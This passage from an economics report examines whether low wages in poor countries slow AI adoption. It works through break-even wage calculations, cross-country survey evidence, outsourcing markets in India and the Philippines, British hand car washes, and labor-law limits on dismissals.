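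The number of invoices matters even more. At a million invoices a year, the connection costs one cent per invoice and the break-even wage falls to 96 cents an hour, so AI saves money in the poor country too. At 10,000 invoices, the connection costs $1 per invoice and the break-even wage is $12.84. A small firm in the rich country would still save money with AI, but wages in the poor country would have to be more than eight times as high for a small firm there to break even.

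A software company could change this result by building the connection once and selling it to thousands of small firms, as with shared vision systems. It could also charge less in poor countries, because serving another customer costs little beyond the tokens. A sewing machine maker cannot do the same, because each additional machine costs almost as much to build as the last.

### Whether AI already costs less than any wage

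In the invoice example, the tokens for an hour of a clerk's work cost 20 cents. A simpler model can cost even less. OpenAI priced GPT-6 Luna at 10 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens (Franzen, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*). If Luna could do the job with the same number of tokens, it would process an hour's worth of invoices for one cent. Counting only tokens, AI already costs less than almost any wage for short office tasks.

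The other costs are smallest when a worker uses a chatbot directly, because nobody has to connect it to other systems and the worker can judge the answers while using it. Even so, to pay for itself, a $20 monthly subscription has to save more than 13 hours of work a month if the worker costs $1.50 an hour, but only 40 minutes if the worker costs $30 an hour. A free version avoids this problem, and any subscription can pay for itself sooner if it improves the work or makes new work possible.

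Unreliable output raises the cost of using AI above the price of its tokens. Suppose the model does a quarter of the invoices so badly that a clerk has to redo them, and the clerk spends a minute checking each bad invoice before finding this out. AI then saves an average of 3.5 minutes an invoice instead of five, and the break-even wage rises from $2.04 to about $2.91 an hour.

Nexithon Technologies' *AI Agents Broke the Token Bill* (2026) reports that an AI agent, a system that works through many steps on its own, uses roughly 1,000 times as many tokens as a chatbot reply. Token use can differ 30-fold between two attempts at the same task. The article also cites a McKinsey estimate that tokens make up only 20–25% of the variable cost of running AI, so a bill based on tokens alone may leave out most of the expense.

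Suppose an agent attempts a programming job that would take a person four hours, and uses two million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens. ModelIndex.ai's *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026) lists OpenAI's more powerful model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The attempt would cost $20, so the agent would break even at a wage of $5 an hour, excluding the cost of checking its work. If only half of its attempts succeeded, each success would cost $40 and the break-even wage would be $10. A programmer who costs $4 an hour would be cheaper in both cases.

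But the agent may send much of the same text to the model again at each step, and OpenAI charges 40 cents per million tokens for repeated input. If 90% of the input is repeated, an attempt costs $6.32. The break-even wage is then about $1.60 an hour if every attempt succeeds and $3.20 if half do, so the agent is cheaper than the $4 programmer in both cases. Nexithon Technologies cites an experiment in which changing the software that directed the models, but not the models themselves, cut the cost per task by 41%. Firms whose engineers know how to set up agents may therefore be able to use them profitably even where wages are too low for other firms to do so.

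Some companies already spend more on AI than on the people who use it. *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chip company Nvidia, said computing cost his team far more than its employees did. It also cites a report that Uber's engineers had used up the company's entire 2026 AI budget by April. Neither example shows that AI cost more than doing the same work by hand. Catanzaro leads a deep-learning team, which needs computing for its own research, and Uber's engineers may have produced much more software than the company had planned.

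### Why businesses barely react to token prices

Token costs do not appear to be a serious obstacle, because businesses do not use AI much less for expensive tasks. In a sample of one million requests that businesses sent to Anthropic's Claude models in August 2025, computing tasks cost over 50% more than sales tasks but were far more common. Among otherwise similar tasks, though, a 1% higher cost was associated with 0.29% less use. If the higher cost caused the lower use, a 10% price cut would increase use by only about 3%.

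*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimated a stronger response, with a 1% price cut raising use by slightly more than 1% in the short run. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many models, found that price had little effect on use overall. Businesses paid high prices for important work, while hobbyists and developers running large volumes of requests moved to cheaper models.

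These figures cover only customers who have already decided that AI is worth buying. A firm that pays its clerks $1.50 an hour, and whose AI system would break even only at a wage of $2.04, does not appear in Anthropic's records. Existing customers may also ignore token prices because tokens are a small part of their spending. In the invoice example, a 10% cut in the price of tokens saves the rich-country firm 0.2 cents out of 67. The firm could have no reason to react to that cut even if it cares a great deal about whether AI saves money.

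## AI adoption in rich and poor countries, and how much wages explain

To test whether low wages keep firms from adopting AI, researchers need surveys that include firms that do not use it. For its 2026 report, the World Bank surveyed 3,813 firms in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand and 392 in the United States, all formal-sector firms with at least five workers. About 20% of firms in the six developing countries had recently used an AI chatbot, compared with 34% in the United States. The shares using AI agents and automated workflows were 10% in the developing countries and 24% in the United States.

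| Technology | Firm size | United States | Six developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 5–19 workers | 24% | 17% |
| Chatbots | 20 or more | 51% | 27% |
| Agents or automated workflows | 5–19 workers | 14% | 8% |
| Agents or automated workflows | 20 or more | 42% | 14% |

The gap is widest among larger firms. American firms with 20 or more workers were three times as likely to use agents or automated workflows as firms of that size in the developing countries. A lack of basic software cannot explain much of this, because larger firms in the developing countries were almost as likely as the American ones to have websites, messaging apps and standard office programs.

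Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely between surveys. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* reports that about 70% of surveyed firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia had adopted AI, twice the World Bank's figure for American chatbot use. A figure based on 392 firms also has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The World Bank used the same survey in all seven countries, so its comparison between them is more reliable than its figure for any one country.

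### ChatGPT use and AI exposure

The gap in AI use between rich and poor countries is much wider among individuals than among firms. In *Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?*, Liu, Huang and Wang (2025) used website traffic to estimate the share of internet users who visited ChatGPT in April 2025. It was 24% in high-income countries, 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7% in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7% in low-income countries.

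The World Bank calculates that an internet user in a high-income country is 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as one in a low-income country, although AI exposure is only three times as high. If people used ChatGPT in proportion to their exposure, other factors would have to explain the remaining twelvefold difference.

The traffic data miss much of the traffic in China, which lowers the upper-middle-income figure, and they leave out AI that companies build into their own software. They can also count a person with several devices more than once, which probably inflates the figures for rich countries. These flaws seem too small to account for a 36-fold gap. The figures are shares of internet users, so the gap among all adults must be wider.

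Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) estimates a much smaller gap, with 24.7% of working-age people in the Global North using generative AI in late 2025, against 14.1% in the Global South. Microsoft counted other AI tools besides ChatGPT, and its Global South includes many middle-income countries as well as the poorest ones. The extreme gap is therefore mostly limited to the poorest countries. In middle-income countries, where far more people live, ChatGPT use was a fourth or a fifth of the rich-country rate.

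### What each explanation predicts

Low wages are one possible reason for these gaps. Others are the mix of jobs and a shortage of complementary inputs such as good internet access, digital records and capable managers. These explanations lead to different predictions about who adopts AI and what they use it for.

If low wages are the main reason firms in poor countries use less AI, the gap would be mostly in AI that replaces workers and costs money to set up, like the invoice system that broke even at a wage of $2.04 an hour. These firms would use free chatbots about as much as American firms do, especially for work they would never have hired anyone to do. The earliest adopters would be firms with well-paid staff or a very large volume of the same task.

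The World Bank's survey partly fits the wage explanation, because the gap between rich and poor countries is wider for agents than for chatbots. But agents also need digital records, connected software and somebody who can set them up, so a lack of these in poor countries would produce the same pattern. ChatGPT use fits much less well. The basic version is free, so low wages should hardly matter, yet the gap in ChatGPT use is far wider than the survey's gap in agent use.

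Comparing occupations also gives only modest support to the wage explanation. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) used agent settings published on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to estimate how far each occupation had adopted AI agents. Better-paid occupations had adopted them more, but the link with pay weakened once the study accounted for whether AI could do the work. Among occupations that require at least a master's degree, the better-paid ones had adopted agents less.

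The World Bank's *AI's impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries* analyzed 25 countries with a combined population of 3.5 billion and found that jobs in the poorer ones were less exposed to AI, partly because more people there do manual work or deal with customers in person. Lack of electricity and internet access lowered exposure further. If the mix of jobs is the main reason poorer countries use AI less, people who do the same work should use it equally in rich and poor countries.

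*Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) uses skills surveys to show that workers in developing countries do much less analytical work than workers in the same highly exposed occupations elsewhere. An accountant who mostly files receipts has less use for a language model than one who prepares forecasts. The true gap in exposure is therefore probably larger than the threefold gap estimated from job titles, but it would have to be far larger to explain all of the gap in ChatGPT use.

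If complementary inputs are the main reason, adoption should vary widely among firms that pay similar wages. In the six developing countries, the World Bank found that firms with above-median management practices were 17 percentage points more likely to use AI than other firms in the same country and sector. Exporters and firms that had recently introduced new products also tended to use it more. The World Bank's estimates imply that a firm with twice the output per worker was less than one percentage point more likely to adopt AI. This fits poorly with the wage explanation, because more productive firms usually pay more.

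These comparisons did not adjust for pay or firm size, so either could explain some of the apparent effect of good management. The World Bank's *How AI travels* has the same problem. About 40% of the investor-backed firms it surveyed in emerging markets used AI, and nearly a quarter of all the firms surveyed used it both internally and in what they sold. Investor-backed firms have better access to capital and advice than most, but they probably also pay more.

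Studies that changed what firms knew without changing wages provide stronger evidence that complementary inputs matter. The World Bank cites a study of start-ups in which hearing about other firms' successful uses of AI raised adoption by 44%. In Kenya, researchers gave small business owners an AI adviser, which helped businesses that were already doing well and hurt those that were struggling. Low wages cannot explain this difference. The owners of struggling businesses more often followed generic advice that did not suit them.

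However, low wages may partly explain why these inputs are missing. A firm that pays its clerks little has less reason to buy accounting software, and ten years later it has no digital records for an AI system to read. A study that adjusts for digital records would then attribute the firm's slow adoption to missing inputs, even though cheap labor was the original cause.

### Firms in aging countries

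The largest study to link scarce labor with AI across countries uses aging as a measure of scarcity. In *Aging Economies and AI Adoption*, Nguyen (2026) of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) examined whether firms in countries with older populations were more likely to have adopted AI or other automation. The study compared 89,380 firms in 144 countries that had answered the World Bank's general business surveys between 2022 and 2025.

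The survey responses Nguyen used were firms' own descriptions of any new or improved process, not answers to a question about AI. A language model sorted the 14,001 responses into those that mentioned AI, those that mentioned only automation or robots, and the rest. A German manufacturer that had replaced hand welding with robots counted as an adopter, while a Danish firm with new ordering software did not. Nguyen classified 50 responses by hand as a check and agreed with the model on 90% of them.

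This gave 1,656 adopters, or 1.9% of the sample. Only 221 of them mentioned AI explicitly, so the main result is mostly about machinery. A firm whose staff had started using a chatbot would not count unless the firm described this as a new process, which helps explain why 1.9% is so far below the 20% in the World Bank's AI survey.

Nguyen measured aging by the old-age dependency ratio, the number of people aged 65 or over for every 100 aged 15 to 64. This ratio ranges from below 3 in the youngest African countries to above 38 in Germany and Japan. After adjusting for income, internet use, firm size, sector, region and year, a country whose ratio was ten points higher had an adoption rate about 0.6 percentage points higher, which is close to a third of the average rate. For firms that mentioned AI explicitly, the relationship was also positive but only marginally significant.

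Something else, such as good schools, could make a country both older and quicker to automate. Nguyen therefore predicted each country's current dependency ratio from the ages of its population in 2000, using worldwide survival rates. Someone aged 40 in 2000 was 65 in 2025 whatever happened to technology in between. Acemoglu and Restrepo had used a similar method in their work on aging and robots. With the predicted ratio, ten extra points raised adoption by 0.9 percentage points, compared with 0.7 in an otherwise identical model that used the actual ratio. (Nguyen's text gives these figures as 0.090 and 0.070, but the coefficients imply the larger numbers.)

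This method removes the effect of recent events but not of older ones. A country's age structure in 2000 reflected decades of schooling, public health and family planning, and these may still affect how readily its firms adopt technology.

Aging had a larger effect on firms that spent more of their revenue on labor, as expected if they were trying to save labor. Nguyen estimates that the coefficient on aging is about 40% larger for a firm that spends half its revenue on labor than for one that spends a tenth. The effect was strongest in firms with 100 or more workers. The statistical evidence for it was clear in middle-income countries and weaker in low-income ones. In advanced economies, Nguyen could not distinguish the effect from zero.

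Aging is only a proxy for scarce labor. In Nguyen's data, where the dependency ratio was ten points higher, wages per worker were more than 40% higher, but so was output per worker. Unit labor cost, measured as labor's share of sales, was therefore about the same after adjusting for income, so the higher wages would give firms little extra reason to automate. The wage explanation could still hold if automation is what raised output per worker, because the similar unit labor cost would then be a result of adoption. The data don't show whether automation or the higher output came first.

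Older populations may also save more, which makes borrowing cheaper and lowers the cost of owning a machine. Two of Nguyen's other checks weaken the labor-scarcity explanation. Slow growth in the working-age population, a more direct sign of a shrinking workforce, did not predict adoption. And when Nguyen weighted the firms to represent each country's whole formal sector, which gives small firms more influence, the effect of aging was no longer statistically significant.

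Some of the country figures are hard to explain by wages. In Moldova, one of the poorest countries in Europe, 8.6% of firms had adopted AI or automation, compared with 9.4% in Belgium, where workers earn several times as much. Income did not predict adoption once Nguyen had adjusted for the other variables. But rich countries also have the most internet users, so it is hard to separate the effects of income and internet use in a model that includes both.

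### Task exposure, usage and job postings

*Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) used a language model to assess 18,797 work tasks separately for each of 124 countries, whereas exposure measures usually treat a task as equally easy to automate everywhere. A task counted as exposed if existing technology could take over a meaningful part of it under local conditions, at adequate quality, reliability and cost. The exposed share ranged from 3.3% of tasks in South Sudan to 61.6% in China.

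Local conditions made a large difference in the poorest countries, where 43.2% of the judgments were for tasks that would be exposed in the United States but were not exposed locally, compared with 6.7% in high-income countries. Many tasks that could be automated in poor countries also did not need AI. More than half of the exposed tasks in low-income countries called for ordinary rule-based software, such as a payroll program. AI was central to only about 35% of them, compared with over 70% in the richest countries.

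Adding these judgments to a model that already included standard exposure scores and measures of a country's readiness for AI improved predictions of how many firms used AI in 19 of 23 European countries. But the Atlas cannot show how much wages matter, because cost is part of its definition of exposure. A task in South Sudan may count as unexposed because clerks' wages are low or because the records are on paper, and the score is the same in both cases. The language model may also have learned from its training data that poor countries use less technology, and simply repeated it.

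Wages alone don't easily explain why China ranks first, since Chinese workers earn much less than American ones. Garg and colleagues found that income and internet use were the best predictors of a country's exposed share. They also analyzed the model's stated reasons, which tended to involve machinery, digital records and connected systems for exposed tasks, and local knowledge and personal trust for unexposed ones. For example, a bank can automate checks on land titles where there is a formal registry, but not where the answer depends on knowing the right official. Because these explanations come from a language model, they suggest what to test but are not evidence of what stops firms from adopting AI.

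Usage data show that AI use in developing countries is concentrated in a few occupations. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) measures how concentrated the value of using Anthropic's models was across occupations from January 2025 to February 2026. Developing countries scored close to 1 on its index, meaning a small group of professionals accounted for nearly all the value. High-income countries averaged 0.4 to 0.5. The World Bank's *From predictions to practice* found that two groups of occupations accounted for nearly three-quarters of AI use in middle-income countries, compared with just over half in high-income ones.

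All three explanations predict this, because professionals in poor countries earn far more than most people there, do the kind of work AI can help with, and are more likely to have a good computer and read English. Fan and Nguyen found that AI use spread more slowly in countries where English was not an official language. A lack of English is a missing input with no obvious connection to wages.

Job postings suggest that firms in poor countries have replaced fewer workers with AI, as would be expected if they adopt less of it. *Who Takes the Hit?* (2026), from AMRO, an economic research office for East and Southeast Asia, describes a study of 555 million online job postings in 84 countries from 2021 to mid-2025. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, postings in high-income countries for the occupations that AI could most easily replace fell by 5.8% relative to other occupations.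 In middle- and low-income countries the change was much smaller and statistically insignificant, though hiring slowed in South Asian firms with foreign customers or owners.

Low wages would produce this pattern by weakening the incentive to adopt labor-saving AI, but so would anything else that slows adoption in poor countries. Among countries with similar incomes, job postings fell more where more people used AI, had more schooling and spoke better English, and where trade in digital services was more important. These differences suggest that inputs that complement AI and the mix of jobs affect how much postings fall. The data are also sparse for poor countries, where they matter most, because many employers there never advertise online.

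### A test that would isolate wages

In all of this evidence, low-wage countries also have fewer office jobs, worse internet access and less experienced managers. Statistical adjustment can separate the effect of wages from the effects of these other factors only if enough countries break the pattern, and few do. A better test would compare similar firms with equal access to AI after wages had risen at only some of them.

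*Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026) used records of American manufacturing plants from 1992 to 2021 to compare similar firms on opposite sides of state borders. The firms could buy the same robots and hired from much the same labor market, but they faced different minimum wages. A 10% increase in the minimum wage raised robot adoption by about 8% relative to the average. According to Fortune (2026), a study of Turkey found that medium and large firms also used more robots after the minimum wage rose by 33.5% in 2016.

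Dai and Qiu, in *Minimum Wage Hikes and Technology Adoption*, studied spending on information technology, which is closer to AI. They found that American workplaces spent between $10,328 and $66,808 more a year on it in the three years after a large increase in their state's minimum wage. The spending could have been on anything from checkout software to new laptops, so the finding does not show how much of the technology replaced workers.

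To repeat the test for AI, researchers would need a wage increase that affected people whose work AI can do. A higher minimum wage may not do this, because many minimum-wage workers clean, cook or serve customers, while office clerks in poor countries often earn more than the minimum. A temporary wage subsidy could avoid this problem. Suppose a government paid part of clerks' wages at randomly chosen firms. If the price brake exists, those firms should adopt fewer agents and automated workflows than other firms but use free chatbots about as much. If missing inputs were the only obstacle, the subsidy would make little difference to the use of either.

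The survey would also have to be much larger than any so far. Suppose 10% of firms use agents and, as with robots, a 10% wage increase raises that share by 8%, to 10.8%. A simple comparison would need about 23,000 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The World Bank surveyed fewer than 4,000 firms across all six developing countries. If a wage increase as large as Turkey's had a proportionally larger effect, about 2,000 firms in each group would be enough.

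## Exported office work and low-paid work in rich countries

A country's average wage is a poor guide to when AI will save money on office work for foreign clients or on low-paid work in rich countries. The companies that decide whether to replace office workers in Manila or Bangalore are often in New York or London, so a survey of local firms can miss much of the pressure on those workers. In rich countries, employers of low-paid workers may pay far less than the average wage and have little reason to automate.

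### The client's comparison

An American bank that hires a call center in the Philippines pays for offices, managers and profit as well as the agents' wages. Suppose the call center charges $12 an hour for an agent and pays the agent $4, while an AI system would do the same work for $5, including the cost of its errors. An American employee who costs $30 an hour would spend six minutes checking the AI's work, which adds $3. The bank would then pay $8 instead of $12.

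The call center would spend $5 on the same AI system and 40 cents on checking to save the agent's $4 wage. A forecaster who looked only at Philippine wages would therefore think the agent's job was safe, even though the client could save a third by replacing the agent.

Checking costs the client more than it would cost the call center. If the bank's employee needed 18 minutes, checking would cost $9 and bring the total to $14, so it would be cheaper for the bank to keep the agent. The call center could also keep the work by cutting its price to $8, in which case AI would reduce the call center's income without doing any of the work.

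The bank already has digital records, good internet access and engineers, so it does not have to wait for these to improve in the Philippines. A client can also supply AI to workers abroad. The Center for Global Development describes a study of 5,179 customer-service agents at a large American software company, 83% of them outside the United States. Access to an AI assistant raised the rate at which they resolved problems by 14% on average, and by 34% among novices and less skilled agents. If the number of problems stayed the same, the company could handle them with about 12% fewer agents.

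### Job postings in South Asia

The World Bank used job postings from 196,202 firms to examine hiring in South Asia before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. After the release, postings for work at the 75th percentile of AI exposure fell by 1.6% relative to postings for work at the 25th percentile. Monthly listings fell by about 20% for the white-collar occupations that were most exposed and easiest to replace.

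Hiring slowed more at local branches of foreign multinationals and at companies that already had foreign customers than at firms with neither connection. According to the World Bank, this is because multinationals can easily move an automated task to another country, and their suppliers face some of the same pressure.

One would expect this pattern if foreign clients were making the decision. But firms with foreign customers probably also pay more than local ones, so low wages could explain part of the slower change at local firms. An economic slump could also have contributed, since interest rates were rising when ChatGPT came out and technology companies in rich countries were cutting their spending. Comparing more and less exposed jobs removes the effect of a slump that hit all jobs equally, but not of one that hit programmers hardest.

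Foreign clients are less likely to explain AI's effect on hiring in China. The World Bank cites a study of Chinese job postings from 2018 to 2024 in which AI reduced hiring most for entry-level jobs, well-paid positions and highly educated workers, especially in larger and richer cities. A programmer in Shanghai may earn several times the national average, so using AI can be profitable there long before it is in a small inland town.

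### Indian IT services and Philippine call centers

India's large IT companies write and maintain software for foreign businesses. Reuters' *AI Reshapes India's IT Services Sector Contracts* (2026) reports that these clients are using AI as leverage to demand steep price cuts. Executives also said they had lost some work because customers were using AI to do it themselves. According to webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026), the bank Nomura expects AI-related price cuts to reduce the industry's revenue by 3 to 4% in the fiscal year ending in March 2027, though the pressure could ease within two or three quarters.

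Long contracts delay these price cuts, but clients don't always wait for the contracts to expire. Dhruvaraj (2026) reports in *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle* that clients are increasingly reopening contracts early because the work now takes less time and fewer people. Clients are also moving from paying for hours worked toward paying for results. A company that bills by the hour loses half its revenue on a job if AI halves the time, so it has the same reason to avoid AI as the Sialkot cutters had to avoid the new die. A company paid a fixed fee for the result keeps the saving until the client negotiates a lower fee.

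Employment is still growing at India's five largest IT companies, which added 16,055 people between April and September 2026, compared with 3,097 a year earlier (Das 2026, *India's Top IT Firms Add 16,055 Employees*). The earlier figure was low mainly because Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the largest of the five, had decided to lay off nearly 20,000 people. New graduates made up 60 to 65% of the net increase, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI removes entry-level jobs first.

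The increase is small for companies that together employ more than a million people. Gaurav Vasu, who runs the research firm UnearthInsights, told Das that the increase was not a sign of revival and that hiring for the full year would probably be the lowest in a decade. Revenue is also growing slowly. EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that revenue grew from the previous quarter by 2.3% at HCLTech, 1.2% at Infosys and 0.5% at TCS, and did not grow at Wipro.

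People who expect the industry to adapt point out that clients need help installing AI, and that the companies already maintaining their software are well placed to provide it. Lower prices may also lead clients to order projects they could not afford before. TCS's AI revenue has reached $3.1 billion a year, roughly a tenth of its total. But if all of this were additional business, total revenue should be growing faster than it is. Business Today's *AI revenue is surging at Indian IT firms* (2026) raises the possibility that much of the AI work replaces older work for the same clients.

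Routine back-office work may be harder to protect than software. In December 2025, AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* predicted that India would lose perhaps half a million jobs in data entry, invoice handling and similar work within three years. The hiring figures for the big IT companies do not test this prediction, because much of that work is done outside them. Such forecasts have a poor record. The Center for Global Development notes that predictions that the United States would lose 30 to 40 million service jobs to offshoring proved far too high.

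The World Bank puts employment in Philippine outsourcing at about 1.3 million. The industry's own association reported about 1.8 million jobs and $38 billion in revenue for 2024, and said jobs and revenue had both grown since ChatGPT appeared. This growth is better evidence about the effects of chatbots and tools that suggest replies to agents than about those of AI that can hold a telephone conversation, which few call centers were using by 2024.

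### Hand car washes in Britain

Low-paid workers in a rich country can also displace machines already in use. Many British petrol stations had automatic car washes when hand car washes, rare before 2004, began to spread. By about 2015, according to The Conversation's *The return of the hand car wash and the UK’s productivity puzzle*, hand washes had taken around half of the commercial market, and expensive machines stood idle while drivers queued to have their cars washed by hand. The article attributes this to cheap labor, since the workers earned the minimum wage or less.

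Ian Clark's *Abandoned spaces and technology displacement by labour* reports on 46 hand car washes in two English cities between 2014 and 2017. He classified 36 as having displaced machines, apparently based largely on their location. Twenty stood on the sites of closed petrol stations. Many such stations had gone out of business, and closed their automatic washes, because supermarkets sold cheaper fuel. Hand washes on these sites may have filled a gap rather than taken business from machines. The ten that operated beside automatic washes at open petrol stations are better evidence of competition.

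Pay was low. In the Environmental Audit Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018), a record of testimony to British MPs, Ian Clark reported that none of the 45 hand car washes he studied paid the legal minimum, then £6.50 an hour. Workers received about 15% less. Enforcement appears to have been weak. The chairman of the Petrol Retailers Association, whose members competed with hand washes, estimated that more than 90% of them were unregulated. According to the GLAA (2018), the British agency that investigates labor exploitation, the MPs' report called for licensing operators and better coordination of enforcement among government agencies.

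Underpayment alone cannot explain the low prices, however. A representative of the supermarkets told the MPs that a wash operating legally had to charge about £6.40 to break even, but a local councillor mentioned a price of £5. Even if wages were the only cost, cutting them by 15% would lower the break-even price only to £5.44. Owners could also save money by evading taxes and letting dirty water run into storm drains. Hand washes under canvas roofs could often open without the planning permission that automatic washes needed as fixed structures, although the witnesses disagreed about the exact rule.

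Hand washes were common in Britain and Ireland but rare elsewhere in western Europe. Ian Clark told the MPs that German authorities would close one within a day or two, usually for breaking environmental rules. This suggests that weak enforcement in Britain and Ireland mattered, since Germany also had low-paid workers and had no national minimum wage until 2015. But Britain and Ireland had also opened their labor markets to workers from the European Union's new eastern members in 2004, while Germany restricted them until 2011, so the comparison can't separate the effect of enforcement from that of the supply of migrant workers.

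Many drivers also liked the result better. Customers told Ian Clark that they could watch the work, and that the workers cleaned alloy wheels more thoroughly than a machine. This preference helps explain why machines sat idle. An owner who has already paid for a machine can profitably cut the price of a wash to little more than the cost of water, power and detergent. If drivers still queue for a hand wash, they probably want something the machine doesn't provide. Or owners may not have tried very hard to compete, because a small shop brought in much more money than a car wash.

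A hypothetical example shows how much customers' preferences can matter. Suppose an automatic car wash costs £30,000 a year to own and run and replaces three workers, so its break-even wage is £10,000 a year per worker. Someone who works 1,800 hours a year earns £11,700 at the legal wage of £6.50 an hour and £9,945 if illegally paid 15% less, so the machine saves money only if the business would otherwise pay the legal wage. Now suppose the business washes 10,000 cars a year and drivers will pay £1 more for a hand wash. Using the machine then loses £10,000 in revenue, which raises the break-even wage to about £13,300 and makes hand washing more profitable even at the legal wage.

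The supermarket chain Tesco provides some evidence that this can happen. After banning independent hand washes from its car parks, it brought in a hand-wash franchise rather than going back to machines. Ian Clark reports that the franchise treated its workers normally. He also describes a leading supermarket, evidently Tesco, as running down its contracts for automatic washes. Given what customers wanted, labor at the legal minimum was apparently cheap enough to compete with machines.

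The number of hand washes has since fallen. In *It feels at last as if we are getting some momentum*, a 2024 trade magazine article, Madderson put it at 5,000 to 6,000, at most half the number ten years earlier. Earlier counts were little more than guesses, but a large fall is plausible. The main minimum wage rose from £6.50 to £11.44 over that decade, and the government fined owners who employed people without the right to work. TransportXtra's *Hand car washes to be focus of illegal worker action* (2025) reports plans for a further crackdown. If cheap labor kept the machines idle, drivers should now be using them more, but some may be washing their own cars instead.

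### Minimum wages and automation in low-paid jobs

Minimum wages allow a better test than car washes because one state can raise pay for many low-paid workers while its neighbor does not. In *People versus Machines* (2018), the economists Grace Lordan and David Neumark used American surveys from 1980 to 2015 to study jobs made up mostly of routine tasks, which are easier to automate. They found that raising the minimum wage by $1 lowered the share of low-skilled employment in such jobs by about 0.4 percentage points. Low-skilled workers in those jobs also became more likely to lose them.

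Lordan and Neumark did not observe whether employers bought machines, and employers can reduce work in other ways. A shop can cut cashiers' hours by closing earlier, and a factory can move. The newer studies found that employers bought more robots and information technology after minimum wages rose, but they do not show how much low-paid service work these purchases automated.

Daniel Aaronson and Brian Phelan (2019) found that a higher minimum wage reduced employment in low-paid jobs involving routine mental work, such as cashiering, but not in those involving routine manual work. Growth in other low-paid jobs made up for much of the loss. Routine mental and manual jobs may have fared differently because shops could already buy self-checkout machines, while employers had no good substitute for most manual workers. If so, a higher wage speeds up adoption only where a suitable machine is on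 sale.

Higher wages may make no difference to whether employers automate. Orley Ashenfelter and Štěpán Jurajda studied American McDonald's restaurants and found no link between minimum wage increases and the introduction of touch-screen ordering. One reason may be that the company was promoting the screens across the country. The screens may also have been cheap enough to be worth installing at any American wage, or have led customers to order more.

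### Cheap work that is also hard to automate

Cleaners and care workers earn low wages in most rich countries, and machines do little of their work. This could be because their labor is cheap, or because it is hard to build a machine that can clean a bathroom or help a frail person dress. If no such machine exists, employers will keep hiring people whether they cost $10 or $40 an hour.

Comparing tasks within one job helps separate the two explanations. Robots already scrub the floors of some airports and supermarkets, which are wide and flat, while people clean the toilets. The same cleaner could do both tasks for the same hourly wage, so low pay cannot explain why employers have automated only the scrubbing. Low pay may still explain why many employers with suitable floors haven't bought robots.

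Care in Japan is harder to interpret. The country is short of care workers but has admitted few from abroad. According to the Center for Global Development, agreements with the Philippines, Indonesia and Vietnam have brought in only a few thousand nurses and care workers since 2008, partly because candidates must pass Japan's licensing exams in Japanese. People still do most of the care, which suggests that the labor shortage has not been enough to produce machines that can do it. But public insurance holds down wages by limiting what care homes can charge, so employers may have less reason to buy machines than the shortage implies.

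The price of equipment matters for some care tasks. Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka studied Japanese nursing homes, using differences in local subsidies for robots that monitored residents or helped staff lift them. Homes that adopted robots employed more care workers, mostly on part-time or temporary contracts. The robots seem to have made workers more useful instead of replacing them, so cheap labor would be a weaker reason for homes to go without robots.

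Low pay and unreliable robots can both discourage warehouses from automating. Ian Clark cites a report that online retailers left fully automated warehouses almost unused in Britain because temporary workers were cheaper. He also cites a 2016 study in which the best robots failed 16% of the time, much more often than the workers. Dropped or misplaced goods add to the cost of using a robot, so a more reliable one would break even at a lower wage, and a retailer might start using it even if warehouse pay had not changed.

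## Labor law, licensing and unions as brakes on AI

Even when an employer could save money by replacing workers with software, a court may rule the dismissals unlawful, a union contract may ban the software, or a licensing law may reserve the work for a qualified person. These rules matter most where pay is high, because employers of low-paid workers often have little reason to automate anyway. Few researchers have measured how the rules affect AI adoption, so some of the best evidence comes from older technology.

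### Permission to dismiss workers in India

Indian factories, mines and plantations above a certain size need the government's permission to lay off workers temporarily, dismiss them for lack of work (which Indian law calls retrenchment), or close. The Industrial Relations Code, in force since November 2025, raised the threshold from 100 workers to 300. According to *Industrial Relations (Central) Rules, 2026* (Dhariwal, 2026), businesses that the central government oversees must apply at least 60 days before retrenching anyone and pay 15 days' wages for each dismissed worker into a fund, which passes the money on to the worker.

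The payment is only about 4% of a year's wages, so it would rarely change an employer's decision. Needing permission is a much bigger obstacle, but the requirement doesn't cover most of the work that language models can do. A garment factory with 400 workers must get permission before it replaces them with sewing machines, but a company that processes invoices in an office doesn't need it, however many clerks it employs.

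Economists have long argued about whether the rule holds back Indian industry. Soundararajan (2025), in *India's Labour Codes*, expects the higher threshold to help firms adapt and to create formal jobs, because firms will have less reason to stay small. Critics expect it to make jobs less secure. Both sides assume that the old threshold changed how firms behaved, but Chang-Tai Hsieh and Benjamin Olken found in 2014 that Indian firms did not cluster just below 100 workers to any meaningful extent. Many firms may have avoided the rule by hiring through contractors, in which case raising the threshold may make little difference to how fast factories automate.

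### Dismissals in China

Chinese law has no rule on AI, so arbitrators and courts have had to apply a general one. L&E Global's *China* (2026) explains that an employer may dismiss a worker if a "major change in objective circumstances" has made the contract impossible to perform and the two sides cannot agree on a new one. The employer must pay severance and give either 30 days' notice or a month's wages. The dispute is over whether replacing a worker with AI counts as a major change.

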